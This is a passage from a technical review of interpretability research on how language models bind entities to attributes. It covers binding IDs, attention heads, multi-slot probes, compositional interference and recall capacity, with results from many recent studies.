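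The evidence favours the second account. In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, rather than through an updated representation of the box. Copying activations from a text with a different swap had a much stronger effect at the answer position than at the end of the swap sentence. The results were similar with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

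Oh and Demberg traced the process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model answered correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when they kept random sets of 38 heads instead. One group of heads selected the place to retrieve from. When they copied this group's attention pattern from a text that required a different box, the model favoured the object at the corresponding place in the original text, rather than an object from the other text.

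The researchers could test directly whether these heads attend by matching IDs. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each earlier token, and it attends most where their inner product is highest. Changing the ID in the query switched the most-attended ID in 47% of cases, and changing the IDs in the keys did so in 31%. If the heads match IDs, making matching changes to both should cancel out. When the researchers did this, the rate fell to 12%, not far above the 6% for random changes.

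The results were less clear in the other models. Gemma3-12B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In two Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect, but changing the query had hardly any, and the two changes did not cancel out when made together. These models also seem to redirect retrieval instead of rewriting the record, but a simple match between IDs does not explain how.

### Why adding a label is enough

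Adding an ID to content does not bind anything by itself. Suppose red and square carry label 1, while blue and circle carry label 2. The sum of the four vectors is

red + square + blue + circle + 2 × label 1 + 2 × label 2

If red goes with circle and blue with square instead, the sum is the same, so labels fail in one vector for the same reason that the four-vector example failed. Labels work in a transformer because each one stays with its content at a separate position, and because attention multiplies the content by a weight, set by the match between labels, before adding.

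This is close to Smolensky's method for reading a tensor product. Suppose that two positions hold contents f₁ and f₂, that their labels have length 1 and a cosine of c, and that a query contains the first label. If attention used the raw matches as weights, it would return

f₁ + c·f₂

Smolensky's network returned the same expression, with c as the cosine between roles, but reducing c in that network also made the copies of each filler less alike. Here, c depends only on the labels, so the model can move them apart while keeping a single direction for red. This improves binding without reducing generalisation. The exponential in real attention can suppress f₂ even when the labels overlap.

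Networks may not need attention to learn such labels. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to match entities with attributes. They found a signature of binding IDs even in multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, and the variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. Multilayer perceptrons usually receive each token on its own input units, so giving each token a separate place may matter more than attention.

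### Crowded labels

Models seem to pack labels into few dimensions, even though labels take up little room. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions attention heads use to match labels. With nine pairs of objects and boxes, heads in Llama 3.1-8B usually matched the order of the pairs in two or three dimensions and the identity of the objects in nine or ten. These dimension counts did not appear to grow with the number of pairs. Swapping the order component between two boxes moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping the identity component as well moved most of it.

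Nine labels in three dimensions cannot all be orthogonal. If they have equal lengths, the lower bound on overlap from the first section gives a typical cosine of at least 0.5, or 0.66 in two dimensions. If each label counts as a feature, the labels are in superposition. One could also treat them as nine values of a single feature, order.

Either way, the risk is that a query for one label also matches its neighbours. Unlike in ordinary interference, errors from many active labels do not add up, because a token usually needs only one order label. Suppose labels are evenly spaced around a circle and the attention scores are 20 times their cosines. With nine labels, the correct one gets 98% of the attention. With twenty, it gets 56% and each neighbour gets 21%. A larger multiplier would concentrate attention on the correct label again, but it would also amplify any noise in the labels.

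The errors that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found near the correct group are consistent with this explanation. Crowding could also partly explain the advantage of items at the ends of a list, because they have neighbours on only one side. It does not explain why the positional signal is wider in the middle, unless the labels there are closer together or noisier.

Attention heads can match items accurately despite superposition. Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions. Accuracy was still about 99% in most settings, including some where the variables needed 12 dimensions and the head had eight. It fell to about 85% when the variables were continuous and the head had eight dimensions. Continuous values can lie very close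 together, which may have contributed to those errors as much as superposition did.

It is harder to judge whether labels also overlap with content features. Feng and Steinhardt added random vectors without disturbing binding. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given label, so this test would miss a few content features that overlap strongly with a label.

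Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) make a more direct comparison in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. They gave models lists that assigned a task to each entity and measured how much the entities' vectors overlapped. Across 29 models, those with more overlap tended to have a lower limit on how many assignments they could recall (correlation −0.52). However, the models came from only ten families, and the researchers no longer had the script that produced the overlap measurements.

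Within seven models, overlap was almost useless for predicting which questions a model would get wrong. Predictions based only on an entity's place in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding overlap improved the scores by less than 0.005. This is evidence against the idea that similar entity vectors cause most of the errors. It is weaker evidence against the idea that crowded labels cause them, because the labels track order, so accounting for an entity's place in the list may also remove the labels' effect.

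## Whether separate codes for separate entities generalise less

A model can store entities at different token positions, but it sometimes stores two in the same vector. After "Alice is tall. Bob is kind", the residual stream at "kind" may represent both traits. If the tradeoff seen in macaques applies there, a model that keeps the two traits in orthogonal directions should rarely confuse them, but a layer that has learned to read Bob's trait should be unable to read Alice's. If attention lets transformers avoid the tradeoff, separate directions should do little harm to generalisation, because the model can still retrieve Alice's trait from her own tokens.

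### Two slots at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey looked for second copies of this kind in Qwen3-32B. They prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The researchers recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character described so far.

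An ordinary linear probe looks for a trait along the same direction wherever it occurs. Their *multi-slot probe* has several linear classifiers, or slots, each with its own direction for every trait. For each character, a router computes a weight for every slot from the activation h, and the probe adds up the slots' scores:

scores for one character = α₁·W₁h + α₂·W₂h + α₃·W₃h + α₄·W₄h

Here W₁ to W₄ are the classifiers and α₁ to α₄ are the router's weights, which sum to 1. Nothing in the training specifies which slot should handle which character.

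With one slot, the probe named 29.7% of traits correctly on new prompts, where chance is 6.7%. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, a third to 54.2% and a fourth to 56.3%, and three more added only two points. The probe was almost perfect for the character being described and good for the one before. It did much worse for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose traits stayed readable throughout. One slot had specialised in the current character and another in the one just before, so Bogdan and Lindsey call them the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. Adding a second slot also gave a large gain in Llama-3.3-70B and in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and neither slot was tied to a particular speaker.

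The probe weights for the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11. This compares the directions along which a probe reads, which can differ from those along which the model writes. When a probe is fitted to read Bob's trait regardless of Alice's, its weights tilt away from the direction for Alice's trait. In the two-value model, if two directions have cosine c, their least-squares readers have cosine −c. Nearly uncorrelated readers therefore suggest nearly uncorrelated directions, at least in that simple case.

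Bogdan and Lindsey also compared the internal layout of the slots. Within each slot, they measured how similar the directions for every pair of traits were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. If the prior-entity slot were a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, this *second-order correlation* would be 1, apart from noise. It was 0.34, uncorrected for noise in the weights, which lowers the figure. Even so, the result suggests that the model doesn't simply rotate Alice's trait into the prior-entity slot when the text moves on to Bob.

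*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) found more in common between roles. Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and modelled the vector at the full stop as a linear transformation of a sum of tensor products. Their model has one vector for "chef", whether the chef is subject or object. It explained over 60% of the variance in three large language models, and it still worked for combinations of word and role that they had left out when fitting it. It could not have predicted these if every combination had an unrelated direction. The two findings are compatible, because a linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others and so change which words look similar in each role.

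### What the model does with the second slot

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey changed the prior-entity slot and checked how the model answered four kinds of question.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model who came after Alice in a list where Bob followed her. They replaced the activations at Bob's and David's tokens with those from another list, in which Alice came just before David. This shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. The effect was larger when they replaced only the keys than when they replaced only the values, the content that attention retrieves. The model apparently answers by searching for a token that records "the previous character is Alice".

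The researchers also asked the model whether any neighbours in a list had opposite traits, using lists where none did. They then tested the effect of *steering*, or adding a vector to the model's activations. At "cool" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they subtracted the average direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite vector made it less likely to. Steering worked when applied to the input to the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately, but not when applied to the keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare the traits at Bob's tokens, where both are represented. Johnston and colleagues had suggested a similar use for separate codes in monkeys.

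Direct questions gave a different result. When Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the trait recorded at Alice's own tokens changed the answer, but changing the copy at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The same happened when they asked for the name of the tall character. If the model used both places to answer, changing the copy should have had at least a partial effect. Steering the copies also made no difference when the model had to recite the whole list. A linear probe could read the trait from the copies, but the layers that answer direct questions did not use them.

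### Two bindings at one token

Most texts don't force a model to use the second copy, because each character has tokens of their own. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote some that seem to:

Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

The object comes last, so the model has to link it to both Alice and Bob at "food" or later. The sentences also reproduce the four-vector example from the first section. The same four words (Alice, prepares, Bob and consumes) belong with both "food" and "drinks", so a model that only adds up their vectors at each object cannot determine who prepares which.

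The researchers made 100 such pairs of sentences and asked about each of the four subject-verb combinations, counting only answers that named one of the two objects. Chance is 50%, but a model could score 75% without holding both bindings. For example, it could link each object only to the nearer subject, storing that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It would then answer the questions about consuming correctly and guess on those about preparing.

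Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Within each family, the stronger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently.

The first of two controls gave every fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", and most models were almost perfect on it. The second kept two subjects and one object but reversed the order, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". A model can then record the preparing at "Alice" and the consuming at "Bob", and the models again did much better than on the original sentences. This shows that they can handle two people sharing an object.

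The test doesn't rule out the possibility that the models struggled with the grammar. Sentences in which two verbs share an object that comes after both are uncommon in English, and the reversed sentences use a more familiar construction. Weaker models may have failed partly because they had seen few examples. The test also provides little evidence about the prior-entity slot itself, since Alice and Bob share a grammatical object here rather than appearing as successive characters in a list.

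Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways the successful models might represent both facts. They might use a conjunctive code, with a single direction for each combination of subject and verb, such as "Alice prepares". They might put Alice and "prepares" in one slot and Bob and "consumes" in another. Or they might spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens, for instance by storing one at the full stop after "food". One vector would hold both bindings only in the first two cases. Patching the object and the full stop separately could distinguish these from the third, but the weights of the two successful models are not public. Their success does show that the other models' failure is not a fixed limit of language models. A model that reasons at length can also avoid the problem by restating the sentence as two simple ones before it answers.

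### A limit of the code or a lack of need

The tradeoff predicts this restricted use of the prior-entity slot. In the two-value model, a correlation of 0.11 lets a reader trained on the current-entity slot pick up about a tenth of the signal from the prior-entity slot. Bogdan and Lindsey found almost no signal carried over.

But the model may never have needed the second copy. Of the four questions, it used that copy only for those where the original was less useful. Alice's own tokens contain everything needed to tell whether anyone is tall, and attention can reach them at any time. They cannot contain the name of the person after her, because that name had not yet appeared, and comparing neighbours is easier when both traits are already in one vector.

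Other work supports this account. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which several operations change the state of things. They found that models retrieve and combine the relevant pieces at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up a picture of the current state as they read. A running record of earlier entities would be of little use to a model that works this way.

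Both explanations are probably partly right. Separate directions keep the model from reporting Alice's tallness when asked about Bob, but they also mean it has to learn each use of the second copy separately. Training seldom taught it those uses because it could attend to the original tokens instead. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require changing the overlap between the slots or blocking attention to the original tokens during training, and Bogdan and Lindsey did neither.

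### One entity in several places

Experiments on stored knowledge come closer to isolating how separate codes limit generalisation. A language model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is, a failure known as the reversal curse. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose that this happens partly because the model represents Mary Stone differently as the subject it reads about and as the object it predicts, so what it learns about her in one role isn't available in the other.

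In their main test, each entity had a single learned vector instead of a name made of several tokens. The training data gave some facts in both directions, so that a network could learn the rule, and others in only one. Ordinary transformers learned to reverse the one-way facts well. The average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the architecture can learn reversal, but it doesn't prove that the difference between roles causes the usual failure, because removing the names also removes the need to recognise an entity from its name.

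Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tracked a similar problem through training. They taught an eight-layer transformer a set of invented facts and some questions that chained two facts together, such as who employs someone's sister. To test whether the network represented the middle entity (here, the sister) consistently, they replaced its representation with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, this made the network answer incorrectly. Later it did not, and the change came as the network began to answer new chains correctly.

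The network still failed on any chain whose second fact it had met only on its own. According to Zhang and colleagues, its upper layers had learned to pass on an answer that the lower layers had already looked up, but could not look one up themselves. When the bottom four and top four layers shared weights, so that both halves had to use the same format, the network handled these chains too. This intervention improved generalisation, whereas the monkey experiments included no intervention. But sharing weights gave the upper layers the lower layers' knowledge as well as their format, so the improvement can't be entirely due to the shared code.

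Neither study measured whether a common code made it harder to keep entities apart, so they support only one side of the tradeoff. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) bears on the other side. It splits the output of attention layers into a part for each of two properties and a part for their combination. In a binding task, the combination's share of the total rose from 9–22% in early layers to 49–82% in the middle layers of three models, while in a syntax task it stayed below 10%. If the two properties are equally strong and the parts are orthogonal, any share above a third makes the subspace correlation negative. A reader that learned to detect one property while the other had a particular value would then tend to give the opposite answer when the other changed. The study found negative alignment in the middle layers of all three models, and such alignment is further from a shared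 code than the orthogonal slots are.

Whether the code for a role carries over to new words is less clear. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained probes to tell whether a word such as "doctor" named the one acting or the one acted on. At the end of the sentence, the probes were about 98% accurate on pairs of words they had trained on but below chance on new pairs. The researchers attribute the below-chance accuracy to the way they set up the probe. At the word itself, the probes scored only 59–64% on a new pair, but they had just two other pairs to learn from. In half the sentences, the word also came before the other participant, and usually before the verb, so the preceding text didn't yet show its role. Even a perfect role code might therefore score no more than about 75% at the word itself.

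### Training networks from scratch

It is hard to tell what made a large model's codes general or specific, because the model has already been trained. Li and Webb built small networks, whose training they could vary. They started from a mechanism in Llama3-70B that Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had described in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

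Yang and colleagues gave the model sequences of random words that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. After two examples, it completed a third correctly 95% of the time. They found that three groups of attention heads did this. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* record whether a word fills role A or B by comparing it with the other words in its example. *Symbolic induction heads* then predict the role of the missing word, and *retrieval heads* retrieve the word that has that role. Disabling the most important heads in any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The role codes were mostly independent of the words but kept some trace of them, so the coding was mostly factorised and slightly conjunctive.

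Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on the same two rules, showing them one example before each question. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. They stored the two words of the question in separate subspaces, one for each role, and rotated these subspaces in the later layers so that the correct word ended up where the output layer reads.

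To measure how general the role code was, the researchers averaged the activations at the last word of many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. They subtracted one average from a new prompt's activations and added the other. The *flip rate* is how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means that one role vector works for many different words, as in a factorised code.

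| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary of 50 words | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten rules instead of two | 95% |
| Any word can fill either role | 98% |
| Every word always fills the same role | near 0% |

The networks with low flip rates in this table could still solve new problems of the kind they had trained on. They had apparently learned a shortcut based on which words tend to fill which roles. Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by swapping the roles of words that had each filled only one role in training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 then failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded even if every word had a fixed role in training.

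A second task tested binding directly. The input was a list such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of real words, and the network had to output "tall". Li and Webb estimated the vectors for the binding IDs from half of the entities and exchanged them on the other half. The exchange flipped the network's answer 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five, and at or near 100% of the time with larger ones. With about 20,000 tokens, the rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token could only ever be an entity or only ever an attribute. Names and adjectives in ordinary text also have fairly fixed roles, so language models might be expected to have weaker binding IDs than Feng and Steinhardt found, but the variety of real text may make up for this.

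Architecture made little difference on the rule task, as on the binding task. The flip rate was 100% both in transformers with separate weights for each position and in those with one projection for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the inner product in attention. Multilayer perceptrons also reached 100%, though they needed about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

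Network size mattered more. With a vocabulary of 50, a transformer with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it could do the task. One with 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% at that stage, and took about 6.5 times as long to develop the general mechanism. Spare capacity seems to have let the larger network rely on a shortcut first. The smaller network had 128 dimensions for 50 words, so it did not need to store the words themselves in superposition, and the result therefore doesn't show that tight packing helps generalisation.

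### Does varied training remove the tradeoff?

In these experiments, variety improved generalisation without making binding worse. A network that had simply traded binding for generalisation should have started to confuse its entities, but the tasks were too easy to reveal such confusion. The networks held at most two pairs, gave each token its own position or input units, and had almost no noise. Longer lists, or several pairs in a single vector, would be a harder test of binding.

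The flip rate also measures a different kind of generalisation from the one in the macaque studies. It shows whether a role vector works with new words, which orthogonal roles do not prevent. Orthogonal roles do make it harder to use a reader in a role it was not trained on. Li and Webb's transformers kept the two roles in separate subspaces even after varied training, but they overcame this difficulty by rotating whichever word they needed into a place where one reader could serve both roles. Probes confirmed the sequence. In the first five layers, they could read a word's role regardless of which rule applied. Only from the eighth layer could they read, regardless of the rule, whether the word was the correct answer.

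Attention does something similar when it brings the contents of different tokens to one place. In both cases the stored code stays near the binding end of the tradeoff, and generalisation comes from further processing, which the network has to learn and which requires additional layers.

Training on a wider variety of roles, rather than words, might help a reader generalise to new roles. By the formula for readers trained on several roles, a reader at a correlation of 0.11 could recover 33% of the signal in a new role after training on four, and 53% after nine. A model could do better if a single linear map turned prior-entity traits into current-entity ones, because it could learn the map from a few traits and apply it to the rest. Zhang and McCoy's shared word vectors suggest that such maps exist for subjects and objects. For Bogdan and Lindsey's slots, the second-order correlation of 0.34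 makes a simple rotation unlikely, but a linear map that also stretches the vectors is still possible. To test this, one could train a model to answer direct questions about ten of the 15 traits from the prior-entity slot, then ask it about the other five.

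## Whether overlap between features causes binding and composition errors

The overlap between slots involves one attribute in two roles, but tight packing can also make different attributes overlap, such as a colour and a shape, or a fact and the language that expresses it. If this overlap helps generalisation, models should be better at combining familiar parts whose directions overlap, whereas they should be worse at it if overlap only adds interference. Lu and colleagues tested this by measuring the angles between a model's representations of separate concepts and using these angles to predict which combinations it would get wrong.

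### Predicting errors from angles

Their measure, *compositional interference*, describes how much the parts of an input overlap. For each part, add up the absolute values of its cosines with the other parts and divide by the number of parts. The compositional interference is the largest result:

compositional interference = max over i of (sum over j ≠ i of |cos(i, j)|) / (number of parts)

Suppose a command contains "jump", "left" and "twice". The cosine is 0.5 between "jump" and "left", 0.3 between "left" and "twice", and 0.1 between "jump" and "twice". "Left" has the largest total overlap with the other two, 0.8, so the compositional interference is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The formula follows from bounds on how well a noisy decoder can recover sparse features. It treats negative overlap as being as harmful as positive overlap, although a ReLU can often remove the errors caused by negative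 overlap.

The vectors for the parts come from other texts, so the researchers can rank combinations by expected difficulty without running the model on any of them. They first tried this on SCAN, an artificial language in which a model translates commands such as "jump left twice" into a series of actions. They trained transformers whose residual streams had 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. The training data covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 examples in total. Accuracy on new commands was:

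| Share of commands in training | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 32 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17% | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| 8% | 47% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 16% | 77% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 80% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

SCAN has only 13 words, so of these models only the one with eight dimensions had to represent them with heavy overlap. That model generalised worst, which suggests the overlap didn't help it combine words. But a narrower model also has fewer parameters, so the overlap may not be why it did worst.

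Comparing commands within a single model avoids this problem. In models that made enough mistakes to analyse, commands with more interference failed more often, with correlations between interference and correctness of −0.04 to −0.28. For example, the model with 12 dimensions and 4% coverage failed on 30% of all new commands, but on 46% of those with the most interference, averaged over different cutoffs for which commands to include.

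### What the controls rule out

Longer commands are harder and contain more words that could overlap, but the relationship between overlap and errors mostly held among commands of the same length. It was weaker for two-word commands, where models often made a different kind of mistake, such as jumping three times for "jump twice". This error confuses "twice" with "thrice", and the measure ignores the overlap between them because "thrice" isn't in the command.

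The failures could also occur because the words or word pairs are rare. Lu and colleagues counted how often each appeared in the training data, and interference correlated more strongly with correctness than either count did in 11 of 13 settings.

Their most demanding control used 75 models trained on identical data, differing only in their random starting point. For each model, they compared how well 75 rankings of the commands predicted its mistakes, with one ranking based on its own angles and 74 on those of the other models. A model's own ranking scored 42 on average, where 75 is best and 38 is chance. This is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.008), so a model's angles do contain some information about its particular mistakes. But the advantage is small, and most of what the angles predict is common to all the models and could come from the commands or the training data.

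### Two-step questions and ten languages

Lu and colleagues then tested pretrained models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, so that an error meant a failure to combine the steps. They measured interference between two vectors, one taken from the end of a phrase like "author of 1984" and the other from the end of "birth year of George Orwell". Llama-3.2-3B failed on 78% of the combined questions. When the researchers grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy across the groups was −0.855.

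That number overstates how well the measure predicts individual answers, because averaging within bins removes most of the other differences between questions. Across individual questions, the correlation was −0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. If interference were normally distributed and had a linear effect, the model would correctly answer nearly 30% of the questions in the half with less interference and about 15% in the other half. The correlations for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were −0.15 and −0.21.

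The sign of the correlation depends on how the data were prepared. Activations cluster by type of question, and the researchers subtracted each cluster's average before measuring the angles. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18, which would suggest that overlap helps. Lu and colleagues explain that the clusters differed in both difficulty and typical interference, which hid the negative relationship within them. Their plots for separate pairs of clusters support this explanation. But the finding concerns differences between questions of similar types, not overlap in general.

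In the third test, a model had to recall facts in ten languages other than English. The researchers represented each fact by its English activation and each language by the directions along which activations varied most in ordinary text. In all ten languages, Llama-3.2-3B made more errors when the fact overlapped more with the language, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. Across ten languages in each of two other models, ranking by interference beat a random order in every case except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Qwen may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-centred fact with the language, because its training data included a lot of Chinese. Averaging over whole topics, such as national capitals, gave weaker results, with a significant correlation in only five of the ten languages for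 Llama-3.2-3B.

This evidence is all correlational because the researchers never changed the angles between vectors to see whether errors followed. For the pretrained models, they also lacked the training data to check how often the facts occurred. The vectors they compared were whole activations, or directions extracted from them. Two activations can point in similar directions because they share a feature, such as "about a person", even if every feature has its own orthogonal direction, so high compositional interference doesn't prove superposition.

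### When composition requires orthogonal directions

Overlap between parts tends to accompany failure, then, but a model might still manage to combine overlapping parts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a network's vectors must look like if it never fails. They describe each input by a list of concepts with one value each, such as red for colour and square for shape. Linear classifiers learn to read every concept from some of the combinations and must then satisfy three requirements:

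- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some vector that the classifiers would assign to it.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all combinations.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

Uselis and colleagues proved that these requirements force a factorised code in which each vector is a sum of one part per concept, and the change from one value to another, such as red to blue, is orthogonal to the changes for every other concept. The proof assumes two values per concept, a fixed network, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Each training set must contain either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus one variation of it for each concept.

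A small example shows where orthogonality comes from. Let the change from red to blue and the change from square to circle both have length 1, with a cosine of e between them. Train a colour classifier on a red circle, a blue circle and a red square, so that the blue square is new. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. If e is zero or positive, that classifier measures how far a vector lies along the red-to-blue direction and puts its boundary halfway between the two circles. The blue circle lies ½ beyond the boundary, and the blue square lies

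½ − e

beyond it. With e = 0, the classifier is as sure of the new square as of the circle. With e = 0.3 it is right but less sure, and with e = 0.6 it calls the blue square red. If the training set contains the blue square instead and the blue circle is new, the classifier gets the blue circle right with its full margin. The result therefore depends on which combinations were in the training set, unless e is zero.

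Exact orthogonality is necessary only because the stability requirement is that the probabilities be identical. If the model only had to answer correctly, the cosine in this example could be almost ½. With more concepts, the overlaps can add up, so each would have to be smaller.

Uselis and colleagues tested these conditions in pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. A sum of one part per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant directions, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with about 0.32 in an untrained network, so training had brought these directions closer to orthogonal. Directions within a single concept had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.55. Models whose vectors were closer to a sum of parts were also better at recognising new combinations.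 This supports the first condition, additivity, but doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality.

The theorem also allows feature superposition. It doesn't restrict directions within a concept, so red, blue and green can overlap. Linear classifiers need at least one dimension per concept, however many values each concept has. Ten concepts with twenty values each have 200 features, counting each value as one, and these could in principle fit into ten dimensions. The theorem also doesn't rule out packing more concepts than dimensions into a language model. It requires every combination of concept values to work, whereas a text mentions only a few concepts at once, which makes sparse coding possible.

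The framework does not cover binding because, as Uselis and colleagues point out, a list of concepts cannot express which attribute belongs to which object. The four-vector code from the first section has exactly the structure the theorem requires but still loses the binding.

### Neurons that respond to several features

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* tried to connect superposition directly with binding. It used CLIP and 500 images of up to five simple objects, with 16 features in total (shapes, colours and positions). It looked for neurons that responded selectively to a few of these features and found, for example, one that responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features with a higher superposition score were closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often. When the researchers asked CLIP for a green square in a picture of a red square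 and a green circle, it highlighted both objects.

The correlation is weak by the study's own account, and the study's score is a poor measure of how much two features share neurons. For each neuron, the score adds the neuron's affinity for one feature to its affinity for the other. A neuron that responds only to circles therefore counts as much towards the pair "circle and pink" as one that responds equally to both. The score rises when many neurons respond to either feature, even if none of them respond to both.

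The classification errors were failures to identify features, where the classifier assigned an image to the wrong feature, such as pink instead of circle. They aren't clearly binding errors either. The green-square example looks more like a binding error, but the study did not test whether the shared neurons caused it.

### How many pairs a model can recall

If crowding causes binding errors, models with more room should hold more bindings. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured capacity as the number of entity-task pairs at which recall had fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, this midpoint grew as

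capacity ∝ (number of parameters)^0.82

Doubling a model's size would raise its capacity by about 77%. The exponent relating capacity to size could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.67 and 1.25, because the models came from only four families.

Size did not help every family, however. In a coarser test that included larger models, the Pythia models reached the halfway point at 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs as their size grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest has a residual stream five times as wide as the smallest, so a lack of dimensions is unlikely to be limiting it. Qwen2.5 models reached the halfway point at 3, 10, 24 and 16 pairs as they grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median was 3 pairs for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Training may therefore matter more than size, though the difference between older and newer models disappeared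 in the finer measurements of small models, which included only three newer ones.

The correlation mentioned earlier between capacity and overlapping entity vectors is also less informative than it appears. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that in seven of eight models, an entity's place in the list accounted for at least 98% of the variance in these vectors, so raw measurements of overlap mostly reflect position. After they subtracted the average vector for each place, the mean squared cosine between entities was 0.006 to 0.009 in all eight models, or a typical cosine of about 0.09. Entity overlap this small and this similar across models can hardly explain why some models recall many more pairs than others.

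Each entity also comes before its task in the text, so its vector cannot contain the whole binding, and a probe on that vector predicted the task no better than chance. At the end of the question, a probe predicted the task correctly 51% to 86% of the time in five models. Binding may depend on the overlap at that point, where the model has to select from the tasks it has retrieved.

### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

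Recall can drop because a model has lost a binding or because it has failed to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, distinguished between these causes in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight entities with tasks, followed by random filler and a question about one entity. They trained a linear probe to read the correct task from the model's activations at the end of the question, then tested it on new questions that the model had answered wrongly.

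The probe found the correct task in about 32% of these cases on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks. Its highest success rate was 65%, on OPT-1.3B. When the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each entity in turn, the probe's answer changed with the entity, which suggests that it was reading a binding and not just a word from the list. So in a sizeable minority of errors, the model had retrieved the correct task but still gave a different one.

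Checking whether the probe agrees with the model's answer helps to detect errors. A score based on this agreement distinguished right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its advantage over a simpler measure, the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, was too small to be certain.

The researchers also used the probe to correct errors. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector that pointed from the average activation for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89%, gained less than a point. Random vectors of the same length corrected few errors. Because the probe was sometimes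 wrong when the model was right, the method also made between 3% and 36% of correct answers incorrect, depending on the model.

This intervention shows that researchers can use the retrieved binding, but it doesn't identify what caused the errors. The added vector points to a particular answer, so it could override a faulty binding mechanism without repairing it. In four other small models, with a fixed layer and strength, the intervention corrected at most 19% of errors. When a later instruction replaced a task with a new one, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors was close to chance among the listed tasks.

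### Competition between items in a list

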